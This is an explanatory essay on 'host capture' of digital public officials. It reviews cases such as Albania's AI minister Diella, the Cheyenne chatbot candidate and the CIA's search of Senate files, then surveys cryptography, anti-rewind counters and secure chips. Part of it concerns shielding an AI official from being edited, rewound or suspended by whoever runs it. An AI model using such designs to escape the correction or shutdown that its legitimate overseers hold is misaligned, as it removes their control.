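Yes, but so far the institutions have all been run by humans. Those running the computers have searched users' files, removed documents from their folders, monitored judges' internet use and, in one disputed case, cut an official off from his email. No one has been proven to have controlled a digital official's decisions through its computers. The best-known AI system with an official title, Albania's "virtual minister" Diella, doesn't appear to have decided anything yet.

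| Case | Host | What happened | Outcome | Rule that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania, 2025–26 | AKSHI, a state agency under the prime minister | Prosecutors accuse the agency's managers of rigging tenders; nobody has shown misuse of Diella | Criminal case open; the Constitutional Court left the decrees in force | AI can't hold public powers, and the state must be able to suspend it |
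| Mayoral chatbot, Cheyenne, 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI shut the chatbot down | The candidate stayed on the ballot and lost | None; OpenAI applied an existing ban on campaigning |
| Senate Intelligence Committee, 2010–14 | CIA | CIA staff searched the committee's drives and read some of its staff's email | The CIA's director apologised; a review board recommended no discipline | None binding |
| US federal judges, 2001 | The courts' own administrative office | It monitored internet use | Judges switched the software off for a week | A judicial policy that dropped email monitoring |
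| Judges in Hesse, Germany, 2010–13 | A state computer centre under the finance ministry | It held administrator access to judges' files | The judges lost their final appeals | Written limits on access, which judges help to enforce |
| International Criminal Court, 2025 | Microsoft | The prosecutor lost his email account; who decided this is disputed | He changed provider, and the court reportedly chose to leave Microsoft's office software | No legal rule; Microsoft says it changed its policy |

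### A minister without a ministry

Diella began on 12 January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in ABC Color (2026). Diella has no building, staff or budget of its own.

In September 2025 President Bajram Begaj issued decrees appointing Edi Rama prime minister for a fourth term and appointing his cabinet. Both made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, a virtual minister for artificial intelligence. Rama promised that Diella would make public tenders completely free of corruption. He called it his daughter, "very loyal" to its father, and joked that it had no cousins to favour. The Austrian magazine Kosmo notes that AKSHI, which hosts Diella, answers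 directly to the prime minister, so the politician responsible for Diella also controls its host.

Parliament approved the cabinet on 18 September 2025. Rama gave Diella the floor during his own speech, and according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* he cited the decree as his reason. Two large screens then played a video in which an animated woman in traditional dress said that she had no personal ambitions or interests. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The government had recorded the minister's first speech in advance and played it when the prime minister chose.

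A year later Diella's part in public tenders was still unclear. EFE cites an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, in which the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. In a video message reported in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the avatar claimed to have had more than 3 million exchanges with citizens and helped with over 160,000 documents, but described procurement as a task still ahead. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told EFE that Diella was essentially a standard online service with a human face and a name.

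The government plans to give Diella more to do. In November 2026 Rama presented a centralised purchasing system in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents. Diella would keep a virtual file on every business, so that firms would no longer have to assemble paperwork for each bid, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. Rama also announced a second system, called Gjoni, and promised that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand.

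Those files would be a form of stored memory, and whoever administers them could alter a competitor's record before the system compared the bids. Manual checks would catch some of these changes, because a firm knows what its own accounts and certificates contain. They would be less effective for a risk score, because the firm might have no independent version to compare it with.

### What prosecutors allege about the agency

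In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) took action against eight people. AKSHI's director general and her deputy went under house arrest. SPAK suspects both of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). SPAK says the group used threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw their complaints.

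Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that the investigation has since grown to 19 procurements, some under state secrecy rules, with a combined ceiling of about 59 million euros. A special court approved the seizure of more than 40 million euros in assets, but an appeal court overturned part of the seizure. By mid-August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but had indicted none of them, and no court had upheld the accusations.

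None of them concerns Diella itself. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which reports on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. EFE reported in September 2026 that there was no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. Neither report cites a technical audit, so they show only that no evidence has come to light.

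The alleged scheme also did not depend on Diella. Prosecutors say officials decided in advance who would win and the group frightened off the other bidders. An AI system that scored bids correctly could still have given the contract to the chosen company if its competitors had already withdrawn.

The case matters for host capture because AKSHI's managers had access to Diella, and anyone who runs it could change its instructions or stored records. Denisa Kele, who teaches information technology at the University of New York in Tirana, told the German broadcaster ZDF that the AI minister could become a well-disguised instrument of abuse if the people suspected of corruption also programmed it. Nobody has shown that the managers abused Diella in this way.

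The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella's avatar uses, filed a separate lawsuit against the government in April 2026, saying she had agreed to play an online assistant, not a minister. She learned of the change from television news. The government rejects her claim.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the two decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister powers that neither the constitution nor any law provides. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

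Most of those reasons are procedural. The court can review general rules in the abstract, but the disputed passages were addressed to one person, the prime minister, and by themselves created no new powers or structures. The court also held that one-fifth of the members of parliament could not bring a dispute over powers between state institutions, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. It therefore did not rule on whether the decrees were constitutional, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026).

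The court found that the decrees had not appointed Diella to the cabinet or to any constitutional office. It described Diella as an AI platform that helps to process data in public tenders and has no legal personality or capacity to act independently. In passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court also said that the rules on who may become a minister, and which other jobs a minister may hold, don't apply to Diella because it isn't a person.

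The court also set limits on any use of AI in government. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official, and that official stays responsible for its use. The state must ensure human oversight, cybersecurity and data protection. It must also be able to suspend a system if there is a risk that someone has manipulated or compromised the data, as Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports.

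Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the case on its merits, because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility. In their view, the government could not excuse Diella's title as a matter of image, since it conflicted with the laws on how the cabinet works. A third judge agreed with the result but objected that the majority discussed questions the claimants never raised. He warned that this might make it harder for others to bring those questions to court later.

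On the majority's reasoning, Albania has no digital official in the sense used here, whatever the government calls Diella. Anyone who tampered with it would be interfering with state equipment, and the official whose powers it was used to exercise would have to answer for the result. This is a sensible way to treat a tool, and it avoids the problem of an altered official that testifies honestly about a false memory, because nobody would accept the tool's testimony in place of the responsible official's explanation.

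The power to suspend an AI system would be more troublesome if a country gave the system a real vote. An off switch is an obvious safeguard for a procurement tool, but it would be as easy to abuse against a member of an assembly as an exception for urgent maintenance, because the host could always claim to suspect manipulation. The court had no reason to consider this, since it had just found that Diella held no office.

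### A chatbot that ran for mayor

Diella also depends on companies outside Albania, and one of them, OpenAI, has already stopped a would-be AI official. In 2024 Victor Miller, a library worker in Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor and promised to let VIC, a chatbot he had built with OpenAI's tools, make the decisions. Miller would have held the office and carried them out.

OpenAI shut VIC down in June, after reporters asked about it. The company said VIC had broken its policy on political campaigning. In a January post about that year's elections, it had said that people could not use its tools to build applications for campaigning or lobbying. Miller talked of moving to Llama 3, a Meta model that anyone can download and run.

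Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, argued separately that an AI system could not run for the office because only a qualified voter may hold it. Local officials let Miller run because he was human. He won about 3% of the vote in the August primary.

This wasn't host capture, because OpenAI had no apparent interest in who became mayor and was applying a rule it had published months earlier. But OpenAI's terms of use determined whether the candidate's decision-maker could operate, and neither voters nor a court had a say. If Miller had won and kept VIC on OpenAI's service, the company could have shut off the city's decision-maker until Miller replaced it. The rule against campaigning might not have covered a mayor in office, but OpenAI could have changed its rules.

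Moving to a downloadable model would have transferred OpenAI's power over VIC to whoever ran the new computer. In a small city that might have been Miller, who could have rerun VIC until it gave an answer he liked. Voters would have had no way to tell whether VIC or Miller was making the decisions.

### The CIA and the Senate's files

The clearest case of a host acting against the body it hosted began in 2009, when the US Senate's intelligence committee started to investigate how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read its documents on CIA computers at a secure building in Virginia, and set up a network there called RDINet, with a separate area for the committee's work. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, later told the Senate that the two sides had agreed in letters that the only CIA employees with access to this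 area would be technical staff, who would not share what they saw with the rest of the agency.

In her March 2014 speech, Feinstein said the CIA had twice removed documents the committee had already received: about 870 documents or pages in February 2010 and roughly 50 more that May. By her account, CIA staff first denied it, then blamed contractors, and then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. The CIA apologised at the time.

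The committee's staff noticed that documents were missing because they had read them and went looking for them again. A digital investigator running on the CIA's computers might not have noticed, because the CIA could have deleted its memory of reading the documents along with the documents themselves. The staff later found an internal CIA review that they believed supported their criticisms of the agency. They printed part of it and took the copy to a safe in the Senate's offices, where the CIA could not delete it.

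That review led to the second dispute. In January 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, told Feinstein that agency personnel had searched the committee's area to find out how the staff had obtained the review. The agency also reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. Feinstein said the search might have breached the constitutional separation of powers.

In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general published a summary of his findings that five CIA employees, two lawyers and three technical staff, had improperly accessed the committee's shared drives or caused others to do so. He also found that the agency's security office had searched all the majority staff's email on the network for keywords and read some of it. The accusation against the Senate staff, he found, was based on inaccurate information. The three technical staff had shown a "lack of candor" when questioned.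 Brennan apologised to Feinstein. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation into either side.

An accountability board under former senator Evan Bayh later reviewed the case and reported in January 2015 that the five employees should face no discipline. It found that the CIA and the committee had informally understood that the committee's work should be protected, but had never agreed on what would happen if the CIA suspected a security breach. Its findings differed from the earlier ones mainly over blame, and it did not dispute that CIA staff had looked at the committee's files.

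No court ruled on the search, and no general rule came out of it. The committee still finished its work and published a long summary in December 2014. The case shows how a host can justify searching its client's files. The CIA was responsible for the network's security, and it used that responsibility to search the files of the people investigating it. An assembly investigating its host would face the same difficulty if its contract allowed access for security reasons, as almost any hosting contract would.

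### Judges who objected to their own network

Judges in two countries have objected simply because whoever ran their computer systems could watch them. In the United States, the systems were run by part of the judiciary itself. The Administrative Office of the US Courts ran the courts' internet connections and used software there to detect, among other things, staff downloading music, video or pornography. In May 2001 the council of judges that governs the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ordered its technical staff to turn the software off, and it stayed off for about a week.

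Alex Kozinski, a Ninth Circuit judge, argued that the monitoring was probably illegal under the federal wiretapping law, and he repeated the argument in an open letter that *The Wall Street Journal* printed that September. The office's director, Leonidas Ralph Mecham, replied that switching the software off had left the courts open to hackers. Both concerns were reasonable, because the same equipment protected the network from outsiders and recorded what insiders did.

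That autumn the Judicial Conference, the body of judges that sets policy for the federal courts, settled the dispute by adopting a policy on internet use. Its technology committee had already dropped the most contested proposals, including the monitoring of email. The judges won quickly because the dispute took place inside the judiciary and they could order the monitoring turned off. Their own technicians ran the regional equipment and obeyed them. If a ministry had owned the network, the judges would have had to go to court.

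Judges in the German state of Hesse wrote their judgments on a network run by a state computer centre, which answers to the finance ministry. The centre's administrators could technically open, copy or delete a draft. The judges argued that this threatened their independence even if no administrator had ever done it, because a judge who suspects that the government can read a draft may write more cautiously.

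In 2010 the Hessian court that hears disputes between judges and their administration ruled partly in the judges' favour. The computer centre could keep running the network only if binding written rules governed how it handled judges' documents, and if the justice ministry checked compliance jointly and on equal terms with the judges' elected representatives. The judges appealed, seeking more. In October 2011 the Federal Court of Justice ruled against them, holding that the technical possibility of access did not by itself violate judicial independence. In January 2013 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear their complaint, and the Hessian conditions remained in force.

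The result is a workable rule for computers that one branch of government controls and another depends on. The executive may run the machines, but the branch that uses them helps write the limits on the host and check that it respects them. Designers of hosting for digital officials could use the same rule. Its weakness is that inspectors would usually rely on logs kept by the computer centre, so a dishonest administrator might leave them no evidence of misuse.

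The German courts' reasoning would also need to change if the judge were digital. They could separate access from interference because an administrator who opens a human judge's draft cannot reach the judge's mind. With a digital judge, the same access would reach the mind as well as the draft, so the mere possibility of access would be far harder to dismiss.

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Donald Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. US sanctions generally bar American companies from providing services to the people they name. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

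Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded in June that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. This doesn't directly contradict the report, since Khan could have lost his account while the court kept its service. *The New York Times* reported that month that Microsoft said it had made the decision in consultation with the court. The public accounts don't establish whether the company acted alone, the court asked it to act, or both thought the law left them no choice.

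No court ruled on Microsoft's action, so it set no legal precedent. The company told *The New York Times* that it had since changed its policies, and that it had not suspended the accounts of four International Criminal Court judges when the United States sanctioned them in June. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government.

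In this case, unlike the others, the host had no quarrel with the official but had to obey the law of a government that did. Khan could keep working because he needed only a new email address. A digital prosecutor on an American company's servers would have lost the only servers that held its state on the day the sanctions took effect, unless someone had already placed a copy elsewhere. Any country that ran its officials on another country's cloud would face the same risk.

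### Why there is no proven case yet

The simplest explanation for the lack of proven cases is that digital officials have had almost no power to capture. Diella had no decisions for anyone to influence, VIC never took office, and the chatbot Grok, whose instructions an insider changed in 2025, held no office. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence about how often digital officials would be captured if they were common.

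The human cases are also only the ones that people noticed. Senate staff remembered the missing documents, the judges knew about the monitoring software, and Khan could see that his account no longer worked. All of them could complain by other means, and the hosts had not affected their judgement. If a host had altered one figure in a committee's files before anyone read it, probably no one would have noticed, and the case would be missing from lists like this one.

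In most of these cases the host also had an ordinary motive, such as network security, published terms of use or compliance with sanctions. The CIA came closest to acting as a captor, because it was hosting an investigation of itself. But the inspector general, who found that CIA employees had read the committee's material, found no attempt to rewrite the committee's conclusions.

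## Can cryptography or secure chips take this power away from the host?

Cryptography and secure chips can take away only part of the host's power. Encryption could in principle stop a host from reading or editing an official's mind, and a small tamper-resistant chip could stop it from copying or rewinding the official. But running an entire official under encryption is still far too slow for practical work. Secure processors are fast enough and already on sale, but their makers don't promise that they will withstand someone with physical access to the machine, which a host has. Neither approach can stop a host from switching the computer off.

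### A mind inside an encrypted home

The most complete design is in *Secure homes for digital people*. Christiano starts with the "home", a small virtual environment that the digital person controls completely. Inside it, the person can decide which messages to hear, keep private files, check signatures and pause at will. Christiano would then obfuscate the person and the home together as one program, distribute that program and, he hopes, destroy every unprotected copy. The home could use terabytes of memory and trillions of operations a second and still add little to the resources needed to run the mind.

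Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can usefully read its inner workings. Someone who holds the obfuscated program can feed it inputs and see its outputs, but can't extract a key hidden inside it. The strongest kind would reveal nothing except inputs and outputs, but software alone can't achieve this for programs in general (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, *HOP*, 2017). Christiano relies on a weaker kind, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a result showing that no efficient obfuscation can do better.

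An official runs for years, while this kind of obfuscation applies to a single fixed calculation. Christiano therefore obfuscates a "controller" that carries out one step at a time and contains a secret key, sk. The host stores the official's state only in an encrypted and signed form, S′[t]. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The host gives the controller S′[t] and the next input.
2. The controller checks the signature on S′[t], and stops if it is wrong.
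3. The controller decrypts S′[t] with sk to recover the real state, S[t].
4. It computes the next state, S[t+1], and the output.
5. It encrypts and signs S[t+1], and returns the result to the host along with the output.

The host never holds the official's state, S[t], in readable form. An administrator who wanted to change the procurement chair's note about failed inspections couldn't find it, because the whole encrypted state looks like random data. If he changed some of the data, the signature would no longer match and the controller would not run. The official's vote-signing key would also be inside the encrypted state, so the host couldn't forge a vote.

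Obfuscation protects the mind only once it is finished. Whoever carries it out has access to the unprotected mind, and the laboratory that scanned the brain or the company that trained the model may have kept a copy. If someone altered the official beforehand, the home will preserve the alteration and hide it from auditors as thoroughly as from the host. Christiano adds that the home's software might have a flaw that leaks the code, which an attacker could look for by sending it trillions of malicious inputs. He thinks writing a secure home will probably be easier in the long run than making the cryptography fast enough.

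### The price of obfuscation

In 2021 Christiano estimated that obfuscation would slow a computation by a factor of something like ten billion. At that rate, one subjective second for a member of the fast assembly would take about 116 days.

Nothing published since then brings the figure near practical use. Communications of the ACM cites a 2016 estimate that an obfuscated program that only recognises one 80-bit number would take three minutes to run and need more than 10 gigabytes of memory, using techniques that cryptographers now consider insecure. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai produced the first construction based on well-founded assumptions in 2020, but Sahai told the magazine that its overhead was too high to be worth estimating. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) gives a running time of multiple days for fairly simple calculations.

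Researchers have greatly improved parts of the process. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate that they have made one major step at least 2^118 times faster, but they still describe obfuscation as "far from practical" because a different step is now the bottleneck. The 2026 roadmap in PSE's *Machina iO*, from a team developing this approach, lists obfuscating programs that take at least 64 bits of input (eight characters of text) as a goal for the third quarter. A common type of digital signature takes 512 bits, so a controller that has to check one is well beyond that goal.

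Christiano would obfuscate only the controller, not the whole mind. Ordinary computers would run the brain simulation, using homomorphic encryption to keep it private and proofs to show that they ran it correctly.

### Computing on thoughts the host can't read

With homomorphic encryption, a computer can add an encrypted 3 to an encrypted 4 and get an encrypted 7 without learning any of the three numbers. It can also multiply encrypted numbers. These two operations are enough to approximate everything a neural network does, so a host could run an AI official without seeing what the official was reading or thinking. Each multiplication uses up some of the encrypted data's capacity for further computing, and the host has to restore that capacity regularly with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

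Christiano guessed that the slowdown would settle at 100 to 1,000 times. The systems of 2026 are slower than that. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 8 billion weights on 128 encrypted tokens (word fragments) in 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100 processor. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a different implementation to run the same model with the same number of private tokens in 94.5 seconds on the same type of processor.

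Neither team gives a time for the unencrypted model, but it can be estimated. Reading 128 tokens takes about two operations per weight per token, or 2 trillion in all, which an H100 can do in around a hundredth of a second. By that estimate, the faster system makes the model about 10,000 times slower, so a member that would otherwise run at 1,000 times human speed would run at a tenth of human speed.

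Using eight H100s instead of one, You and colleagues cut the time to 25.3 seconds, which is only 3.7 times faster. Homomorphic encryption also needs far more memory. *Rosemary* (2026) puts the overhead at 1,000 to 100,000 times, and cites about 112 terabytes for the same 8-billion-weight model, which normally fits in 16 gigabytes. The methods are improving quickly, though. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, an older method took 1,651.9 seconds, more than four times as long as their own.

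These systems also assume that the host behaves better than a captor would. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn from the data it handles. They don't consider servers that break the protocol or refuse to work. The server also holds the model's weights in readable form, so if the official were such a model, its host could retrain it even without being able to read its thoughts.

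Someone also has to hold the decryption key. In Fan and colleagues' design, a client encrypts a question on its own computer and decrypts the answer there. A digital official exists only on the host's machines, so it has nowhere separate to do this. If a human aide kept the key, the aide could read the official's entire mind. Christiano proposes avoiding this by hiding the key inside an obfuscated controller. Until obfuscation is practical, the key would have to be kept in a secure chip or by an institution outside the host.

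### Proving that the host ran the right mind

In verified delegation, a host does a long computation and attaches evidence that it followed the agreed program. Checking the evidence takes much less computation than repeating the work. Christiano suggested that the controller check the host's work this way, and guessed that the overhead could end up closer to 2 times than to 100 times.

The idea is easiest to see in the multiplication that takes up most of a language model's running time. The host multiplies a table of weights M by a list of numbers x and claims that the answer is y. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, check the claim by testing whether

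(eᵀGᵀM)x = eᵀGᵀy

Here e is a random list of mostly zeros, so the test uses only a few numbers. On its own, such a spot check would usually miss a single false entry in y. G is an error-correcting code that spreads one false entry over many positions, so a few random checks will probably hit it. Anyone can compute GᵀM in advance from public weights. With this method, a laptop and a desktop computer used a model with 400 billion weights, far too big for either, and produced 7 to 33 checked tokens a second. The server did almost no extra work, but the laptop or desktop has to perform the remaining steps of the model itself, so it has to take part in the computation throughout.

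A self-contained proof, which anybody can check later, takes the host more computation. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. In *Sable* (2026), Solberg proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one processor, or about 0.02 seconds per token. That is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, within the range Christiano guessed. But Solberg's proofs aren't private, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a model's secret weights. Anthropic's FlashProve system hides the weights. Merbaum and colleagues report that it takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token of the 400-billion-weight model after a 1,024-token prompt.

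An assembly whose members run a thousand times faster than humans might be able to prove their computation for important votes. If a member spends its last ten subjective minutes on a decision, that takes 0.6 seconds of clock time, and the proof would take about 30 seconds. Checking one of Solberg's proofs takes another 19 to 56 seconds on a single ordinary processor core. The chamber would therefore wait roughly a clock minute, or 17 subjective hours, before it could be sure of the vote. Proving everything the member ever thought would need about fifty times the hardware needed to run it. Proving training is harder still. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system in which proving one step of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself, which would be a heavy burden for an official that learned by updating its weights.

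The host can produce evidence with far less computation if the assembly accepts weaker assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the host commits to a record of its computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof for the same 7-billion-weight model takes 388.3 seconds. The checker then examines a small random part of the record. The method assumes that neural networks behave in a certain way, roughly that a different computation would leave a visibly different record, and a host trying to change one vote has a strong reason to look for an exception.

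A proof also needs whole-number arithmetic, so Solberg's system runs a rounded version of the model. On a standard text, the rounded version's first choice of next word matches the original's only 86.3% of the time. It scores about as well as the original on ordinary tests of knowledge and mathematics, at least for the two models he tested that way. But because the two versions would sometimes say different things, an assembly that wanted proofs would have to appoint the rounded version from the start and treat it as the official.

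Christiano wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the slowdown for the whole construction fell to a factor of 2, but that 10 or 10,000 was also quite plausible. Proofs without privacy now slow computation by a factor of about 50, and encryption without proofs slows it by about 10,000. An official that needed both would probably run slower than with either alone. He expected the slowdown to stay too great for most digital people, though a state might accept it for a hundred legislators.

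### A counter against rewinding

Encryption and proofs still leave the host free to rewind the official, because every rerun could come with a valid proof.

To stop this, Christiano adds a small tamper-resistant device that holds its own secret key and a counter, k. When the host submits an input x, the device signs the pair (x, k) and adds one to k. The controller runs the official's next step only if the device has signed the input with the right step number.

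Suppose a member of the assembly is at step 501 and the host shows it a letter about a flooded town. The device signs the letter with the number 501 and moves on to 502. The letter doesn't persuade the member, so the host restores the snapshot from step 501 and writes a better letter. The device will now sign the new letter only as number 502, and the controller rejects it because the restored member is still at step 501. The host can replay the first letter, but the member will respond as before, provided that the signed input also fixes any random choices the member makes. The host therefore gets one try, instead of 30,000, with a script that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working.

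The counter also prevents unauthorised copying. The official can still choose to make a second instance of itself, but it needs the public key of another such device, ideally signed by the manufacturer to show that the device is genuine. An official can also start without a counter and adopt one later, when it finds hardware it trusts.

An outside institution could do the counting instead, so that nobody would need to trust a chip in the host's building. But every new input would have to make a round trip to the institution. For a member running at 1,000 times human speed, a ten-millisecond trip would feel like ten seconds, which would make conversation painfully slow. A fast assembly would therefore want its counters nearby, where the host could reach them.

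A counter also makes backups harder to use, because it can't distinguish a host that rewinds a member to cheat from one that restores a member after a fire. A backup from last week would run again only if somebody had kept all the signed inputs since then and replayed them in order. Replaying them at normal speed would take another week, or 19 subjective years. The assembly could let some authority approve exceptions, but whoever controlled that authority could then rewind members.

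A host might also get round the counter by training a model to imitate the official and testing arguments on the imitation. A legislator's speeches and letters, for example, are mostly public and could be used as training data. Testing on an imitation would be less reliable than testing on an exact copy, but no chip can prevent it.

### Devices that give up one secret of two

Christiano also describes a version that needs simpler hardware. Each device holds two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. A trusted manufacturer gives every device a serial number n, and the two secrets are the manufacturer's signatures on (n, 0) and (n, 1).

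To advance the official by one step, the host gives it the next input and the serial numbers of 100 fresh devices for the following step. The official hashes these into a 100-bit string. The host must then supply one secret from each of the current 100 devices, and the matching bit determines whether it is the first or the second. If the host later tries a different input from the same snapshot, the string will differ in at least one place. The device for that place has already released its other secret and can't release a second, so the host can't answer.

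A hundred devices per step would be too few in practice. A host could try inputs offline and expect to find two with the same 100-bit string after about 2^50 attempts, which is within reach of specialised hardware. Around 256 devices per step would fix that. The devices are used up as the official runs, so even a member that received its inputs in one batch per minute of clock time would use about 370,000 a day. The method looks better suited to protecting a few decisive moments than a whole term of office.

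Christiano's last version replaces the trusted device with a small quantum computer. It relies on the fact that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. The controller knows a secret held in such a state, and before each step it requires the quantum computer to change the secret irreversibly and prove that it has done so. He calls this version much sketchier than the rest and gives it at least an 85% chance of working, though it still needs some new ideas. It would fail against an attacker whose quantum computer was big enough to run the whole home. It also wouldn't protect against copies made before the official set up the secret. Cryptographers are pursuing related tools, such as the one-shot signatures of the 2026 paper, in which a quantum key can sign only one message.

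### Secure chips in use today

In 2017, Nayak and colleagues proposed using secure hardware instead of mathematics to get the benefits of obfuscation, and the industry has gone in that direction. In confidential computing, a processor keeps a program's memory encrypted with keys that never leave the chip, so the machine's administrator can't read or change that memory while the program runs. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell processors with some version of this. Xia and colleagues describe such hardware as fast, and Merbaum and colleagues call its performance practical.

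The same chips offer remote attestation, a signed statement that shows a distant party which software the chip is running. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer installed. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature and compare the hash with the approved one. This closes the gap left by an ordinary hash check of the stored weights, provided the attested program checks the weights as it loads them. That program should check the official's standing instructions too.

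Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. It combines attestation with a public log. Apple publishes the software for every production release in the log, which outsiders can inspect and nobody can rewrite without detection. A user's phone encrypts its request so that only servers running software in the log can read it. The servers give administrators no general remote access and keep nothing from the request after replying.

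A fast assembly could adopt a similar rule and refuse votes from any member whose chip attested to unlisted software. A host could then no longer give one member a secret version, but it could still list a bad version openly and hope that nobody examined it in time. If it published the update one clock minute before a vote, the other members would have 17 subjective hours to study it, while human auditors would have only that minute.

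An official also needs a memory that lasts for years, which Apple's servers avoid keeping. The chip has to save this memory to disk whenever the machine restarts. It can encrypt and sign the file, but older files also have valid signatures, so the host could return last week's version. Confidential computing therefore needs Christiano's counter, or something like it, to prevent rewinding.

In 2025 researchers broke the protections of leading secure processors from Intel and AMD. Both companies replied that these products were not designed to resist attacks requiring physical access to the machine, and AMD said it planned no mitigation. That may be a tolerable answer for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, since the cloud company has a reputation to lose and little interest in the bank's files. It is a poor answer for a digital official, who needs protection from the host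 itself, because the host owns the building where the machine is kept.

Secure chips and cryptography can also be combined. Merbaum and colleagues describe a trusted processor that hides a model's numbers with random masks, sends most of the multiplications to untrusted processors, then removes the masks and checks the answers. With a model of 72 billion weights, the trusted processor took 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to prepare masks in advance. This resembles Christiano's controller, with a chip in place of the obfuscation. An assembly built this way would need fewer trusted chips and could guard them better.

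### Hardware that enforces rules

In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which would go further than today's secure processors. FlexHEG would put a second processor beside each AI chip to monitor it, and seal both in an enclosure that resists or reveals tampering. The design would be open for anyone to inspect. It is meant to let companies and countries prove claims about how they train and use AI without revealing their secrets.

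The useful part for a digital official is the combination of a monitor and a physical seal. The monitor could certify that the chip was running the listed weights and count the official's steps, and the seal addresses the weakness that Intel and AMD left out of scope. But this is a proposal, and nobody knows yet how well such an enclosure would hold up against a state or a large company with months to work on it.

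The flexibility is also a risk, because somebody can update the rules the monitor enforces. An update that made the chips stop running certain software would switch off every member that depended on them, wherever the chips were and whoever owned the building. A captor might find the power to sign such an update more useful than control of any single data centre.

### What each technique stops

The table assumes that each technique works as its designers intend.

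| Host's power | Homomorphic encryption | Proof of correct running | Encrypted home | Encrypted home with counter | Secure chip with attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mind | Stops it, except for the keyholder | No effect | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Edit the mind | Hides what to edit, but doesn't prevent changes | Exposes it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it, if the software checks everything it loads |
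| Deceive with false inputs | No effect | No effect | Stops forged messages where the real sender signs | Same | Same, if the software checks signatures |
| Copy | Host can run copies but not read them | No effect | Host can run copies | Stops it | Stops it, if the key never leaves the chip |
| Rewind | Host can rerun, but sees only what becomes public | No effect | Host can rerun | Stops it | Only with a counter that survives restarts |
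| Pause or switch off | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Deception is the hardest of these to deal with by technical means, because the official has to rely on outside information to learn about the world. A home that checks signatures would reject a forged inspection report, but it can't help if the inspector never signs reports or the host doesn't deliver the true one. The official could be suspicious of unsigned claims and notice when an expected report didn't arrive.

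The host can defeat every design by cutting the power. An encrypted official cannot act if nobody will run it, and only replicas on other hosts could keep its seat occupied. Encryption may even make a captor more likely to switch off a hostile member, because the captor can no longer edit it.

All three methods still require trusting someone, though no longer for everything. A secure chip requires trusting its manufacturer, which could sign a false attestation for a machine that protects nothing, and whose government could order it to do so. Homomorphic encryption requires trusting whoever holds the key. The counter requires trusting the maker of the device, which may be the easiest of the three to arrange because the device is simple enough for several countries to build and inspect for themselves.

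## Who should own, run and audit the computers of public offices?

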